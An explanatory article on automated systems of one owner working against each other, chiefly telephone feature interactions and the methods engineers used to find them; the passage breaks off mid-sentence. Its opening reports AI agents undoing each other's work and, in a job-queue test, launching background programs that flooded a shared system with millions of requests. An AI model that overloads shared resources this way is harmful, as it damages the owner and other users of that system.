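# Automated systems of one owner working against each other

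## How can machines with one owner work against each other?

Automated systems that belong to one person, firm or agency can cancel, block or undo each other's work even when none of them is broken. Engineers ran into this in telephone exchanges, in the heating and cooling of buildings and on trading desks well before AI agents existed. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a recent case. Researchers gave three AI agents the job of moving the same program from Python into another programming language, with a different target language for each agent. At the start, none had any information about the other two. The agents ended up undoing each other's work because no finished program could satisfy all three sets of instructions.

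An AI agent is a language model inside software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or e-mail, observes the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a simple prompt by this loop. The agent gets its instructions as text. These include standing orders from whoever deployed it and a task from a user or an orchestrator, which is a program or agent that assigns tasks to other agents and receives their results.

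### What counts as a conflict

The owner is the person or organization that all the systems act for and that bears the losses when they conflict. A local goal is a target, such as "keep this room at 21 degrees" or "rewrite this program in Rust", that someone sets for one system without considering the targets of the owner's other systems. A shared variable is anything that two or more systems read or change, such as a room's temperature, a phone call, a stock position or a file. A conflict occurs when one system, by correctly pursuing its local goal, undoes another system's work toward its own goal, blocks that work, or makes it harder or more expensive.

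Systems in conflict are each working correctly, which distinguishes a conflict from a malfunction. A rough test is to switch off the other systems. A thermostat with a bad sensor still overheats the room when the air conditioner is off, while a conflict ends as soon as one of the systems involved stops. The test can mislead because some faults appear only under a load that another system creates, but it helps prevent the common mistake of replacing a working part when the room's temperature never settles.

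Unlike in an attack, nobody intends the loss in a conflict between two systems with the same owner, and both designers were trying to serve that owner. Passwords and access checks do little against such conflicts because both systems are authorized to have the access they use.

When two pricing programs belong to one airline, their gains and losses fall on the same company, and someone there has authority over both. Reid and colleagues, who wrote for Australia's industry department, call this singular governance, in which one organization sets every agent's objectives and permissions and can reach the whole system. This includes software that a supplier runs on the owner's behalf. When the programs belong to different airlines and undercut each other, one firm's loss may be the other's gain, and the remedy lies in contracts, regulation or competition. An owner's system can also start dealing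 with another party's machine without any decision by the owner, as when a customer sends an agent to talk to a company's customer-service agent in their place.

### Five forms

Conflicts take at least five forms, all of which can turn up in an ordinary household.

1. Contradictory targets for one variable: a heater works to hold a room at 22 degrees, an air conditioner works to hold it at 20, and both run all afternoon.
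2. Competition for a limited resource: two backup programs start at midnight on the same internet line, and neither finishes by morning.
3. A loop in which each system undoes the other's last step: one photo program files pictures by date, another files them by place, and the pictures move back and forth between folders.
4. One system bypassing another's restriction: the router blocks a website, and a privacy feature in the browser fetches the page through an outside server that the router lets through.
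5. Actions that cancel out: on the first of the month a savings app moves 50 pounds out of the current account, and a budgeting app moves 50 pounds back in.

These kinds of conflict overlap. The heater and the air conditioner, for instance, also cancel each other out. The photo programs react to each other, so they can go on forever, whereas the two money apps follow their own calendars and would each make the same transfers if the other did not exist. A conflict can also hurt only one side. When the browser gets around the router, only the router's goal fails.

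Some conflicts are also easy to miss. The room with the heater and the air conditioner may stay at a pleasant 21 degrees, with the electricity bill as the only sign of trouble. Competition for a resource tends to be easier to notice. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. Asking for a slot more often makes sense for any single agent in such a queue, but it ruins the queue when they all do it. The agents set up background programs that asked 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

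Each of the older fields has its own name for this problem. Building engineers call it fighting thermostats, telephone engineers call it feature interaction (one feature behaving differently because another is present), and securities firms call it self-trades, in which a firm's own orders are matched with each other.

### Two causes

According to *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008), people in an organization typically control different actions, act on different information, and have different goals. The same is true of machines. Control over different actions is just division of labour, but differences in goals and information cause conflicts.

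First, the machines may have conflicting goals. Suppose a shop runs one program that sends out discount offers and another that manages stock. A certain offer adds 5 to the marketing program's score but takes 8 from the stock program's, because the goods run out and the shop has to reorder at a bad price. The owner loses 3 overall. The marketing program still sends the offer, and would do so even if it could forecast the stock program's loss perfectly, because its own score doesn't include that loss. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) describes in game-theoretic terms how team members who each pursue an individual objective as well as possible can settle on a result worse than the best the team could reach.

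Economists studied this problem in firms long before software made the decisions. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a conglomerate of semi-autonomous subunits whose head must find pay rules that lead managers to report accurately and make good decisions for the whole. Groves expected that employees far down a hierarchy might pursue objectives quite different from the organization's, particularly where its leaders lack the information to monitor them. Software isn't paid, but people still set its targets, and a department that sets the target for its own system has little reason to include costs that fall on other departments.

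The other cause, scattered information, can operate even when every goal agrees. The economist Jacob Marschak isolated it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) by beginning with what he described as a particularly simple form of organization, the team. He and Roy Radner later defined a team in their 1972 book as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). In a dictionary entry, Radner (2018) adds that the members also share beliefs, but they control different decision variables and may base their decisions on different information. Since no member has a motive to cheat or compete, anything the team loses compared with a single decision-maker who sees everything is due to the scattered information.

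Suppose programs A and B share a server that can run one large job a night. Each finished job is worth 10 to the owner. If both programs start a job, the server crashes, neither job finishes and the owner loses 6. A has a job waiting on five nights in ten and B on eight nights in ten, independently of each other. In ten nights, on average, both have a job on four, only B on four, only A on one, and neither on one. Both programs have the same payoff, the owner's total, but each has a record only of its own queue.

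| Rule | Result over ten nights | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Each program starts a job whenever it has one | 5 jobs finish, 4 crashes | 26 |
| Only A ever starts jobs | 5 jobs finish | 50 |
| Only B ever starts jobs | 8 jobs finish | 80 |
| Both queues are visible to both, and A waits when B has a job | 9 jobs finish | 90 |

Under the first rule, each program makes the obvious choice for its own queue, and the server crashes on four nights out of ten. Full information raises the total from 26 to 90. Assigning the server to B in advance raises it to 80 without any messages between the programs, so communication adds the last 10.

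Tuning each system separately is not guaranteed to reach the best arrangement. Suppose an engineer inherits the rule that only A starts jobs, which gives a total of 50, and tries to improve one program at a time. Letting B start its jobs too lowers the total to 26, and stopping A lowers it to zero, so the engineer keeps the rule and never finds the arrangement that gives 80. Team theorists call such a rule person-by-person optimal, and *The common-information approach to multi-agent teams* (Mahajan, 2024) uses the concept to explain why team problems are hard. With a single decision-maker, a designer can pick the best action for each possible observation separately. With two, the best action for one depends on the other's entire rule, so the problem can't be split up this way.

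The two causes need different remedies, and Ui gives a way to tell them apart. More information never makes a group worse off if its members share a goal and use the information well, but it can if their goals differ. An owner can therefore ask what would happen if every system had access to all the information. The two programs on the server would stop crashing it, but the three agents with different target languages would still have instructions that cannot all be carried out.

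Language models that can communicate do not always share the decisive fact. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, in settings such as hiring or property buying. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were each known to only one agent. The agents could discuss the choice before voting. Groups running the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time.

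### Why owners divide control

It would probably be sensible to merge the two programs on the server into one system with all the facts and all the controls. In many other settings merging has drawbacks, and the easiest to calculate is the loss of speed.

Collecting complete information takes time, and the information becomes outdated in the meantime. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, build on Marschak and Radner to calculate when the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of completeness. Suppose two sensors report independent signals, each with mean zero and variance σ², and the task is to estimate the signals' current average. An estimate from one fresh reading misses the other sensor's half of the average, so its mean squared error is σ²/4. With both readings, each τ seconds old, the error is (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)), where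 T is the coherence time, a measure of how slowly the signals change. After one coherence time, the best forecast of a signal is about 37% of the old reading. The two errors are equal when τ = (T ln 2)/2, or about 0.35T. If the coherence time is ten minutes, one sensor's current reading therefore gives a smaller error than both sensors' readings from four minutes ago.

Systems that affect each other more strongly justify a longer wait for the overview. In another of the paper's models, each decision-maker has a penalty for its own action, and all of them share a penalty on the total. For two decision-makers, the formula gives a crossover of about 0.14 coherence times when the shared and individual penalties have equal weight, and about 0.83 when the shared penalty has nine times the weight. All of these figures compare a purely local view with a purely global one. Moeller and Krishnamachari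 do not include a controller that combines its own fresh reading with the old overview. Such a controller can do no worse than with either alone, because it can ignore whichever is less useful.

Firms often end up with separate agents without anyone having weighed the choice. A firm buys its accounting software from one supplier and its calendar from another, and both now include an agent. Its sales department sets up one assistant and its legal department another. Reid and colleagues found from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that firms had plenty of agents but rarely built systems to connect them. The agents still interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Merging them would mean replacing products that work and getting departments with separate budgets to agree on one set of priorities.

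Secrecy is another reason. A company may not want the system that answers customers to have access to payroll. Developers train language models to deal with one user at a time, and Reid and colleagues warn that the models cannot reliably use information for one party while withholding it from another in the same conversation. Denying the customer agent access to payroll data is therefore safer than instructing it not to reveal the data.

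Dividing work among agents also limits the damage from failures. An agent that can change only one database can damage only that database. Using different models helps too, since copies of one model tend to fail together. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some owners also split a task so that one part can stop the other. Firms have long separated the person who requests a payment from the person who approves it, and they can do the same with agents. When the approving agent blocks the requesting one, this fits the definition of a conflict even though the owner intended it.

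## What is the feature interaction problem in telephone software?

Telephone companies split the handling of a call among many small programs, largely for commercial reasons. Before the 1960s, the exchanges that connected callers were mechanical, and adding a service usually required new equipment. Computer-controlled exchanges let companies offer new services by adding software. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave (1999) dates telephone features from that change and writes that engineers have thought of telephone software as a collection of features ever since.

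Households got most of these features later. In *Functional Paleontology*, Antón and Potts (2000) examined the call guides in Atlanta's telephone directories from 1950 to 1999 and found that services arrived in bursts. Speed calling, three-way calling, call forwarding and call waiting came in 1980, and call blocking and call tracing in 1989. They regard privacy services partly as a reaction to services that make people easier to reach. A subscriber could therefore easily pay for one feature that lets more calls through and another that stops them.

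Bredereke (2004) explains in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements* that separate features suited the marketing department, because a company has to advertise what is new, sell different functions to different customers at different prices, and do it quickly. If each new feature is a self-contained addition, nobody has to rewrite the existing descriptions of the system. Different developers usually wrote the features at different times and tested each one alone or with one particular service.

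The Intelligent Network, an international standard for adding features to exchanges, had the same structure. It described an ordinary call as a series of steps, such as collecting the digits, choosing a route and ringing the phone. At certain steps the exchange suspended the call, ran a feature, and then resumed the call at nearly any other step. A feature could therefore change almost anything about a call. But features could not build on each other. Bredereke (2002) points out in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* that each feature attached directly to the basic call, and its developers could work as if no other feature existed.

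### Definitions

Zave defines a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose". A telephone system has the form B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is basic telephone service, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever rule the engineers use to combine them. A feature interaction is any way one or more features affect what another feature does.

Feature interaction is broader than conflict, because the change one feature makes to another's behavior can be an improvement. Interactions are hard to find by reading the software's documentation, because each feature's description leaves out the others and an interaction arises only when features are combined.

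Accounts differ on when engineers noticed that feature interaction was a general problem. *About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's website, says the early 1980s, while Bredereke says the end of that decade. Industry and university researchers have held workshops on the problem since 1992.

### Three calls that go wrong

Suppose Bob subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. With call waiting, a second caller hears ringing while Bob hears a tone, and he can put the first caller on hold to answer. With forwarding on busy, the exchange sends any call that arrives while his line is in use to another number, say his assistant's. If Carol calls while Bob is talking to Alice, the busy line triggers both features. The exchange must either play Bob the tone or forward the call to his assistant, so one feature fails to do what the subscriber expects of it (Calder, Kolberg and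 colleagues, 2002, *Feature interaction*). Each feature works correctly alone because the exchange then has only one instruction for a busy line.

Real exchanges have a rule for this. One Cisco exchange gives call waiting priority, according to *Feature Interactions* (2007), a chapter in its manual. The first extra call waits, and any further call goes to the forwarding number. Calls are also forwarded when call waiting is impossible, for instance while Bob is still dialling. Cisco fixed these priorities, and the telephone company that buys the exchange cannot change them.

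In the next example from Calder and colleagues, Alice subscribes to outgoing call screening, which blocks calls to numbers on a list, and she has put Carol's number on the list. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy.

1. Alice dials Bob's number.
2. The screening feature compares that number with her list, doesn't find it, and allows the call.
3. Bob's line is busy, so his forwarding feature sends the call to Carol.
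4. Carol answers, and Alice's phone has reached a number that it was supposed to be unable to reach.

Alice did not get what she expected. The screening feature checked the number she dialled, as it should, and the forwarding feature sent a call from a busy line to the number Bob chose. Refusing to forward the call would have met Alice's expectation but not Bob's.

The same thing can happen on one telephone line. Bredereke describes parents who block certain numbers to restrict their children's calls. A teenager sets the family's line to forward calls to a blocked number and then dials the family's number. The exchange screens the number dialled, which is not blocked, and forwards the call to the blocked number.

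Applying forwarding first and screening the result would fix this but break something else. Suppose a subscriber has blocked all long-distance calls and later forwards his calls to a friend's house in a neighbouring town, where he'll be staying. With the order reversed, the exchange screens the forwarded part of each incoming call, treats it as long-distance, and blocks it, so he receives no calls.

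In Zave's example of a forwarding loop, a company offers its office workers a mobility service, which records where each worker is and sends calls there. When Alice signs up, the exchange starts forwarding calls from her office number to the service. When she works at home, the service sends those calls to her home phone. When she returns to the office, her record changes to "office", so the service sends each call to her office number. The exchange then forwards the call back to the service, and the cycle repeats.

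Alice expects calls to reach her wherever she is, but they don't when she is at her own desk. Each feature is correct by itself. Forwarding sends every call made to her office number to the mobility service, and the mobility service sends each call to the location in her record. A tester who tried the service from home, a hotel and a car would find nothing wrong.

### A test for interactions

Many formal studies of feature interaction use the same basic test, which Calder and colleagues set out. Take a feature F1 and a statement φ1 about what it should achieve, and a feature F2 with its own statement φ2. Each feature, added to basic telephone service without the other, makes its own statement true. With the symbol ⊨ for "satisfies", this is

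F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2.

Now combine the features and ask whether both statements are still true:

F1 + F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2 ?

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the answer is no, the features interact.

In the screening example, F1 is Alice's screening feature and φ1 is "no call that Alice places reaches Carol". F2 is Bob's forwarding feature and φ2 is "any call that finds Bob's line busy goes to Carol". When nobody has forwarding, Alice can reach Carol only by dialling Carol's number, which the exchange blocks, so φ1 is true. When Alice has no screening, Bob's forwarding makes φ2 true. If both features are installed and Alice calls Bob while his line is busy, the call must go to Carol to satisfy φ2, but that would make φ1 false. Better programming can't make both statements true, so someone has to drop or narrow one of them.

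The test's result depends on how people word the statements. Suppose an engineer replaces φ1 with "the exchange refuses any call in which Alice dials a number on her list". This accurately describes how screening works and remains true after Bob gets forwarding, so the test finds no interaction, although Alice's phone still reaches Carol. Calder and colleagues caution that what the method can find depends on the details of the properties.

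Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, avoid this problem by stating an assumption behind screening, that if Alice is connected to someone, the exchange has screened that person's number. In the forwarded call, the physical connections from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol together make a logical connection from Alice to Carol. The exchange never screened Carol's number, so the assumption is false.

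The forwarding loop can also pass the test. One feature's statement is "calls to the office number go to the mobility service", and the other's is "the mobility service sends each call to the place in Alice's record". Both statements are true on every trip around the loop, yet the desk phone never rings. To catch the loop, someone has to add a statement about the whole system, such as "every call to Alice eventually rings a phone", which neither feature's developer had an obvious reason to write.

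### Why old guarantees stop holding

Adding a feature to a telephone system can make true statements about the old system false. Before anyone had call forwarding, a call to Bob's number could ring only Bob's phone. With forwarding, it can ring Carol's instead. Ordinary logic differs because it is monotonic, meaning that a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already followed from the old ones. Bredereke uses forwarding as his example because it both prevents calls to the original destination and makes new calls to another one possible.

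Because of this non-monotonicity, a feature's test results can go out of date even when nobody changes its software. A screening feature that passed every test in a system without forwarding may fail in a system with it. Before forwarding was added, the number dialled matched the phone reached, so the developers of screening could treat them as the same thing.

According to Bredereke, forwarding changed the meaning of "a call" without anyone saying so. The Intelligent Network represents a forwarded call as two ordinary calls joined together. When Alice reaches Carol through Bob, one call runs from Alice to Bob and the other from Bob to Carol. A feature that blocks calls from Alice to Carol by checking each call separately will therefore block neither.

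Engineers can't ban features that behave like this, because customers buy features to change what the telephone does. Calder and colleagues report that new features nearly always require some change to the original service.

### Causes

Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction. She doesn't match them with examples, but it is easy to find cases that fit.

| Cause | A case that fits |
|---|---|
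| A feature makes an exception to a more general one | A feature that turns away non-urgent calls disconnects a caller whose calls the subscriber had specially arranged to forward |
| The people on a call have conflicting goals | One feature displays the caller's number and another lets the caller hide it |
| Several treatments exist for one condition | Call waiting and forwarding both apply to a busy line |
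| One feature fills a role that another refers to | A sales group's feature picks Bob to take a call, but his phone is off and his personal voice mail answers |
| Several people use a protocol meant for two | Alice and Bob each put the other on hold to take another call, and when Alice comes back she is the one on hold |
| The technology changes | A call waiting feature from the days of voice-only calls cuts off the picture in a video call |
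| Features compete for a resource | Call waiting and three-way calling each need a circuit called a bridge, and the exchange gives each line only one |
| One signal has several meanings | The # key starts a new call in a credit-card calling feature and is part of logging in to voice mail |

Only the cause in the second row requires people who want different things. Most of the others can arise on a single subscriber's phone. Zave expected internet telephony to relieve only the shortage of signals, which existed because the old telephone had just twelve buttons and a hook. Bell Canada had worked around that shortage by making its calling card customers hold the # key for at least two seconds to start a new call, so that a short press could go to voice mail.

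A collection of 22 numbered examples from Bellcore, an American telephone research company, became the standard reference. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) sorted the examples by cause because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Their classification, also used in the longer 1994 version, has three main groups. In the first, a new feature violates an assumption behind an older one, such as what a number refers to or who controls a call. The second comes from the limits of the network, such as the small number of signals a telephone can send. The third comes from difficulties found in any system spread over several machines, including competition for resources and bad timing.

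In one of the timing examples, two features block each other by accident, even though both people want to talk. Alice calls Bob, finds his line busy, and asks the exchange to connect them when he hangs up. Bob hangs up and immediately asks the exchange to call back his last caller, who was Alice. Each feature tries to connect the call but gets a busy line, and the same thing can happen again if both retry. The call would have gone through if only one of them had used a feature.

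In other examples, the user is mistaken about what the telephone is doing. Bredereke, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, found 12 such confusions in eight of the 22 examples. In one, Bob hangs up while another caller has him on hold. His phone may ring again, and he answers, thinking it is a new call, but hears nothing.

### Interactions that people want

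Zave complains that most of the literature treats every feature interaction as bad. Her main counterexample is a set of features for handling busy lines, such as forwarding the call, interrupting the person talking, trying again later or offering voice mail. Each feature has an action, a condition under which it applies, and a priority. When several apply at once, the exchange carries out only the one with the highest priority.

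Suppose feature B1 applies under condition E1, feature B2 applies under condition E2, and B2 has the higher priority. When both conditions hold, the exchange ignores B1, although B1 should act according to its description. This is a feature interaction by Zave's definition, and the composition test would report it as one, but the engineers intended it. The priority rule lets them add B2 without changing the condition for B1 from "E1" to "E1 and not E2", and without making similar changes for every later addition.

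Cisco's rule for call waiting and call forwarding works in much the same way. Whether the two features conflict therefore depends partly on whether someone has decided which goes first and whether the subscriber likes that decision.

Some features are also more useful together. A doctor calling patients from home can use an identification feature that displays her practice's number instead of her home number. If a patient calls back after she has gone out, the call goes to the practice number, and another feature there locates her. If the patient had dialled her home number, nobody would have answered.

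Zave accepts that some combinations of features are always bad, such as those whose rules contradict each other. A combination is also bad if it breaks a well-established principle for the whole system, but she says telecommunications has few such principles. In the remaining cases, whether a combination is good or bad often depends on what somebody wants, and the exchange may have no record of that.

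In her example, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. Whether a call for Alice should go on to Carol depends on why they forwarded their calls. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is working at Carol's desk for the day, the call should follow him there. But if Bob is on holiday, Alice has borrowed his office, and Carol is Bob's secretary, the call should ring in Bob's office, and only calls dialled to Bob should go to Carol.

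The forwarding settings are identical in the two cases, so engineers cannot tell them apart by analyzing the software. The difference is why each person set up forwarding. Engineers can learn the reason only by asking, for instance by offering one feature for "my secretary takes my calls" and another for "I am at this desk today". Bredereke credits Zave with the general version of this idea, that features should be purposes rather than mechanisms.

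### One subscriber or several

When call waiting and forwarding on busy clash on Bob's line, Bob owns both. The mobility loop also has a single owner, whether one counts Alice or her employer. But in the screening example with Alice, Bob and Carol, the features serve two different people, Alice and Bob, and neither has authority over the other's settings.

Zave's list of bad interactions includes more conflicts between features of one subscription. Call blocking stops an unwelcome caller, but voice mail then treats the call as unanswered and lets the caller leave a message. In an e-mail example, Bob uses a forwarding service to write to Alice under a false name. When he goes on holiday, he turns on an automatic reply, which answers her next message from his real address. He can't undo that by switching off either feature.

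In the benchmark, as Au and Atlee summarize it, eight of the 22 examples involve a single user, ten involve several users, and four are interactions between customers' features and the network's own functions, such as billing. These figures only roughly indicate who owns the conflicting features. In one example, a subscriber gets around screening by calling their own number. The benchmark counts this among the cases with several users, although both features belong to one subscription. In the teenager's version, the parents own both features, but the teenager sets off the conflict on purpose.

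Two telephones can conflict in the same way whether they have one owner or two. In an example Zave describes, Bob's phone forwards a call to Carol's, which rings even though Carol has turned on a do-not-disturb feature, because that feature ignores forwarded calls. If Bob and Carol are friends with separate telephone contracts, they'll have to settle this between themselves, but if they work for one company that pays for both lines, the company is the owner and can set a rule for both.

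### How common interactions are

In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight common telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling and emergency calls. Engineers had already identified and specified 37 interactions between these features, involving 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Griffeth, who worked at Bellcore, was concerned that users had to learn arbitrary rules about which features stopped working when others were on.

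Her share of 20 in 28 probably doesn't apply to telephone features in general. She chose popular features that all deal with the same few events on a subscriber's line, and the total includes interactions that engineers wanted. The number of pairs to check still grows quickly as features are added. The 38 features that Bredereke lists for the first version of the Intelligent Network make 703 pairs and 8,436 groups of three. According to Bredereke, telephone switching systems had hundreds of features by 2002, and 300 features would make 44,850 pairs.

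## How did telephone engineers search for feature interactions?

For years, telephone companies relied on experienced designers to notice feature interactions. This worked while there were few features and most came from the company that had built the exchange, as Reiff-Marganiec explains in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (2002). But companies kept adding features, and n features make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

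Researchers developed several search methods that differ in how much engineers must know about each feature. A filter works from a one-line description, whereas a model checker needs a detailed model. Run-time methods can work without design documents, but they detect a conflict only during a call.

### Filtering

Between 1995 and 1997, the European project P509, whose partners included Deutsche Telekom, France Télécom and Telia, divided the work on feature interactions into four steps, which were preparing descriptions of the services, filtering, detailed detection and finding solutions. Filtering is a quick, rough check that discards harmless combinations so that engineers study only the rest. The project did not specify which filter to use. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) presented one that product managers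 and sales consultants could use without knowing how the software worked.

Their model has three users, A, B and C, and a "treatment", which is any tone or recorded announcement that the network plays to a caller. The notation (A,B) means a connection from A to B. The description of a service consists of the connection before it acts, the connection afterwards, and the triggering party, meaning the party at whose end of the call the service starts. For unconditional call forwarding, which diverts every incoming call, the description is

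triggering party B: (A,B) → (A,C).

A calls B, and B's forwarding connects A to C. For outgoing call screening, it is

triggering party A: (A,B) → (A,Treatment).

In one description, A calls B and A's screening feature plays A an announcement instead of connecting the call. The descriptions leave out ordinary telephone service, when things happen, and data such as the numbers on a screening list. Without the list, a screening feature blocks every call in this model, which is acceptable because the filter only has to establish whether a call could go wrong.

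The letters stand for roles, so the program compares two services in every possible arrangement of the parties. It keeps one service's description fixed and renames the parties in the other. There are 3! = 6 arrangements for three users and 4! = 24 for three users plus a treatment. The program skips impossible ones, such as an announcement that subscribes to call forwarding. It checks each remaining arrangement against six rules and flags it if any rule fits.

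| Rule | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both services have the same triggering party and start from the same connection | Call waiting and forwarding both act on B's busy line |
| 2 | Each service produces the connection from which the other starts | B forwards to C, and C forwards to B |
| 3 | One service diverts a call to another user, and the other sends the diverted call to a treatment | B forwards A's call to C, whose number A has blocked |
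| 4 | One service reverses a call, and the other sends the reversed call to a treatment | B's phone calls A back, but B has blocked A's number |
| 5 | One service diverts a call, and the other reverses the diverted call | B forwards A's call to C, and C's phone later calls A |
| 6 | One service reverses a call, and the other diverts the reversed call | B's phone calls A back, and A's phone forwards the call to C |

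Rule 1 is easy to apply by hand. For example, call waiting and forwarding on busy both have B as the triggering party and start from the connection (A,B), so the filter flags them. Call waiting leaves the connection unchanged, while forwarding on busy changes it to (A,C).

Rule 3 also requires that the two starting connections have the same caller but different destinations, and that the triggering parties differ. In the earlier example, Alice (A) has blocked Carol (C), and Bob (B) forwards his calls to Carol. This works out as follows.

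1. Forwarding on busy has triggering party B and changes (A,B) to (A,C).
2. Screening, with B and C swapped, has triggering party A and changes (A,C) to (A,Treatment).
3. Forwarding produces (A,C), which is the connection from which screening starts.
4. Both starting connections begin with A, one ends at B and the other at C, and the triggering parties are B and A. The filter flags the arrangement.

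Without the swap, screening changes (A,B) to (A,Treatment), which means that Alice has blocked Bob himself. Forwarding still produces (A,C), but screening no longer starts from (A,C). None of the six rules fits, so the filter correctly discards the arrangement. The exchange refuses Alice's call before Bob's forwarding can act on it.

Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on 12 well-known services, including voice mail, do-not-disturb and an alarm call. These make 66 pairs. Fifteen pairs had 24 call configurations each, 30 had 18 and 21 had 6, for a total of 1,026. The program finished immediately and flagged 95 configurations (about 9%). Rule 1 accounted for 54, rules 3 and 6 for 13 each, rule 5 for seven, rule 4 for five and rule 2 for three.

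Kolberg and Magill examined the configurations that the filter had discarded and found no interactions. This matters more than the number of false alarms, because in normal use nobody rechecks the discarded configurations.

The saving is much smaller when counted in pairs. Ten of the 12 services have triggering party B and start from (A,B), so rule 1 flags all 45 pairs among them. The filter can therefore clear at most 21 of the 66 pairs completely. For the other pairs, it shows the engineer which calls to look at.

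Every flagged configuration had something questionable about it, but whether it was a problem often depended on the subscriber. If Bob forwards Alice's call to Carol and Carol's phone later calls Alice back, Alice may be puzzled by a call from a stranger, but if Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice is probably expecting the call.

The trial shows less about unfamiliar services, because Kolberg and Magill chose well-known ones so that they would know the right answers. They also judged the results themselves. Their method covers only pairs of services and one connection at a time, which rules out three-way calls. It also leaves out time, so some services have identical descriptions, such as call waiting and automatic callback, which redials a busy number once it is free.

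A filter that uses more detail doesn't necessarily discard more. Reiff-Marganiec describes a filter by Nakamura and colleagues that starts from a map of each feature's behavior. It removed about half of the possible scenarios, and about 42% of the remaining ones led to interactions. This trial and Kolberg and Magill's used different features and counted different things, so they don't show which filter is better. Kolberg and Magill's filter takes far less work, though, because a company adding a service writes one new description and doesn't have to change the old ones.

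### Model checking

Someone still had to study the flagged combinations closely. Most researchers used formal methods, which describe software in mathematical or logical notation precise enough for a program to analyze. A model checker is a program that explores all the states a system can reach. *Spin Model Checking*, an introduction to Bell Labs' SPIN model checker, defines a state as the complete set of a system's data values and control points. In a telephone system, one state might be "Alice is talking to Bob, Carol's phone is idle, and Bob's forwarding is on".

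The search starts from a state such as "all phones are idle". The checker finds every state that one action, such as Alice picking up her phone, could lead to, then every state one action beyond those, and so on until no new states appear. If it reaches a state that breaks a requirement, it can show the engineer the sequence of actions that led there.

Calder and colleagues describe several things that researchers have counted as an interaction. One is a broken property, as in the composition test from the previous section. Another is a deadlock, where the call cannot continue, for instance because two features are each waiting for the other. A third is a state with two possible next steps and no rule for choosing between them, such as when Bob's line is busy and has both call waiting and forwarding. A checker can find deadlocks and undecided choices without a statement of what each feature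 should achieve, so Calder and colleagues thought these general criteria might be better at finding interactions nobody had predicted.

The main difficulty is the number of states. If one phone with its features has 50 possible states, two such phones have up to 50² = 2,500 combined states, four have up to 6.25 million, and eight have up to about 39 trillion. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the number of possible ones still grows quickly with each added phone or feature. In 2001, Calder and Miller published a full check of systems with four users and two features, which was a notable success. Other researchers reduced the work by treating identical phones as interchangeable or by examining only some of the possible behaviors.

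*Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) reports an experiment that showed this limit. Du Bousquet ran a model checker, Lesar, on 12 pairs of features that her team had already tested with another program, Lutess. Lutess simulates users who pick up, hang up and dial at random, within realistic limits, while a separate program checks for broken requirements. Lutess had found 12 interactions in these pairs, and Lesar found six of them. Lesar ran out of time or memory on the four pairs that contained the other six, and cutting the number of users from four to three didn't help.

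However, random testing can't prove that no interaction exists. For some simple pairs of features, Lesar proved that every requirement held, whichever users had subscribed. Even these pairs involved more than 2,000 states and 17,000 steps between them.

A proof about a model can also mislead if the model is inaccurate. Du Bousquet's team once proved a property that turned out to be false, because they had put too many restrictions on the simulated users' actions. Calder (1998), in *What use are formal design and analysis methods to telecommunications services?*, warned that the software in use could differ greatly from its specification, and that much of it was old and undocumented. She saw little evidence that formal methods had uncovered unknown interactions, and most analyses could handle features only in pairs.

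The best-known industrial exception came from Lucent, the American equipment maker that owned Bell Labs. Holzmann and Smith checked a significant part of the call-processing software for its PathStar access server, which Lucent advertised as having more than 80 features. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes their system, FeaVer, which kept a database of the feature requirements and the latest results. An engineer could start a new check from a web browser, and the model checker would run in the background. For each violation, FeaVer showed either a chart of the messages exchanged or a step-by-step trace through the source code.

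An engineer can follow a trace through the source code to see whether the fault is in the software or only in the model. Holzmann's *Logic Verification of ANSI-C code with SPIN* presents a tool that extracts a model directly from a C program, making the model less dependent on hand-written descriptions. Telephone switching software was among the tool's intended uses. The engineer still chooses how much detail to keep, and therefore which errors the check could miss.

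### Catching conflicts during a call

Filters and model checkers both require someone to describe the features beforehand. This became less realistic as governments opened telephone markets to competition. Two companies' features might interact for the first time during a customer's call, and neither company would show the other its code. Researchers therefore also worked on run-time detection, which finds conflicts while the system is operating.

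Most proposals add a feature manager, a program that controls the messages between the features and the telephones. Early managers used tables of which features could be active together. The tables were simple to apply, but somebody had to fill them in, with an entry for every pair of features. A new feature in a network with 300 others would need 300 entries.

Marples and Magill designed a manager that needs no such tables. It places each feature in a wrapper, or "cocoon", which passes messages in and out and can restore the feature to an earlier state. The feature itself remains unchanged. Reiff-Marganiec explains the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

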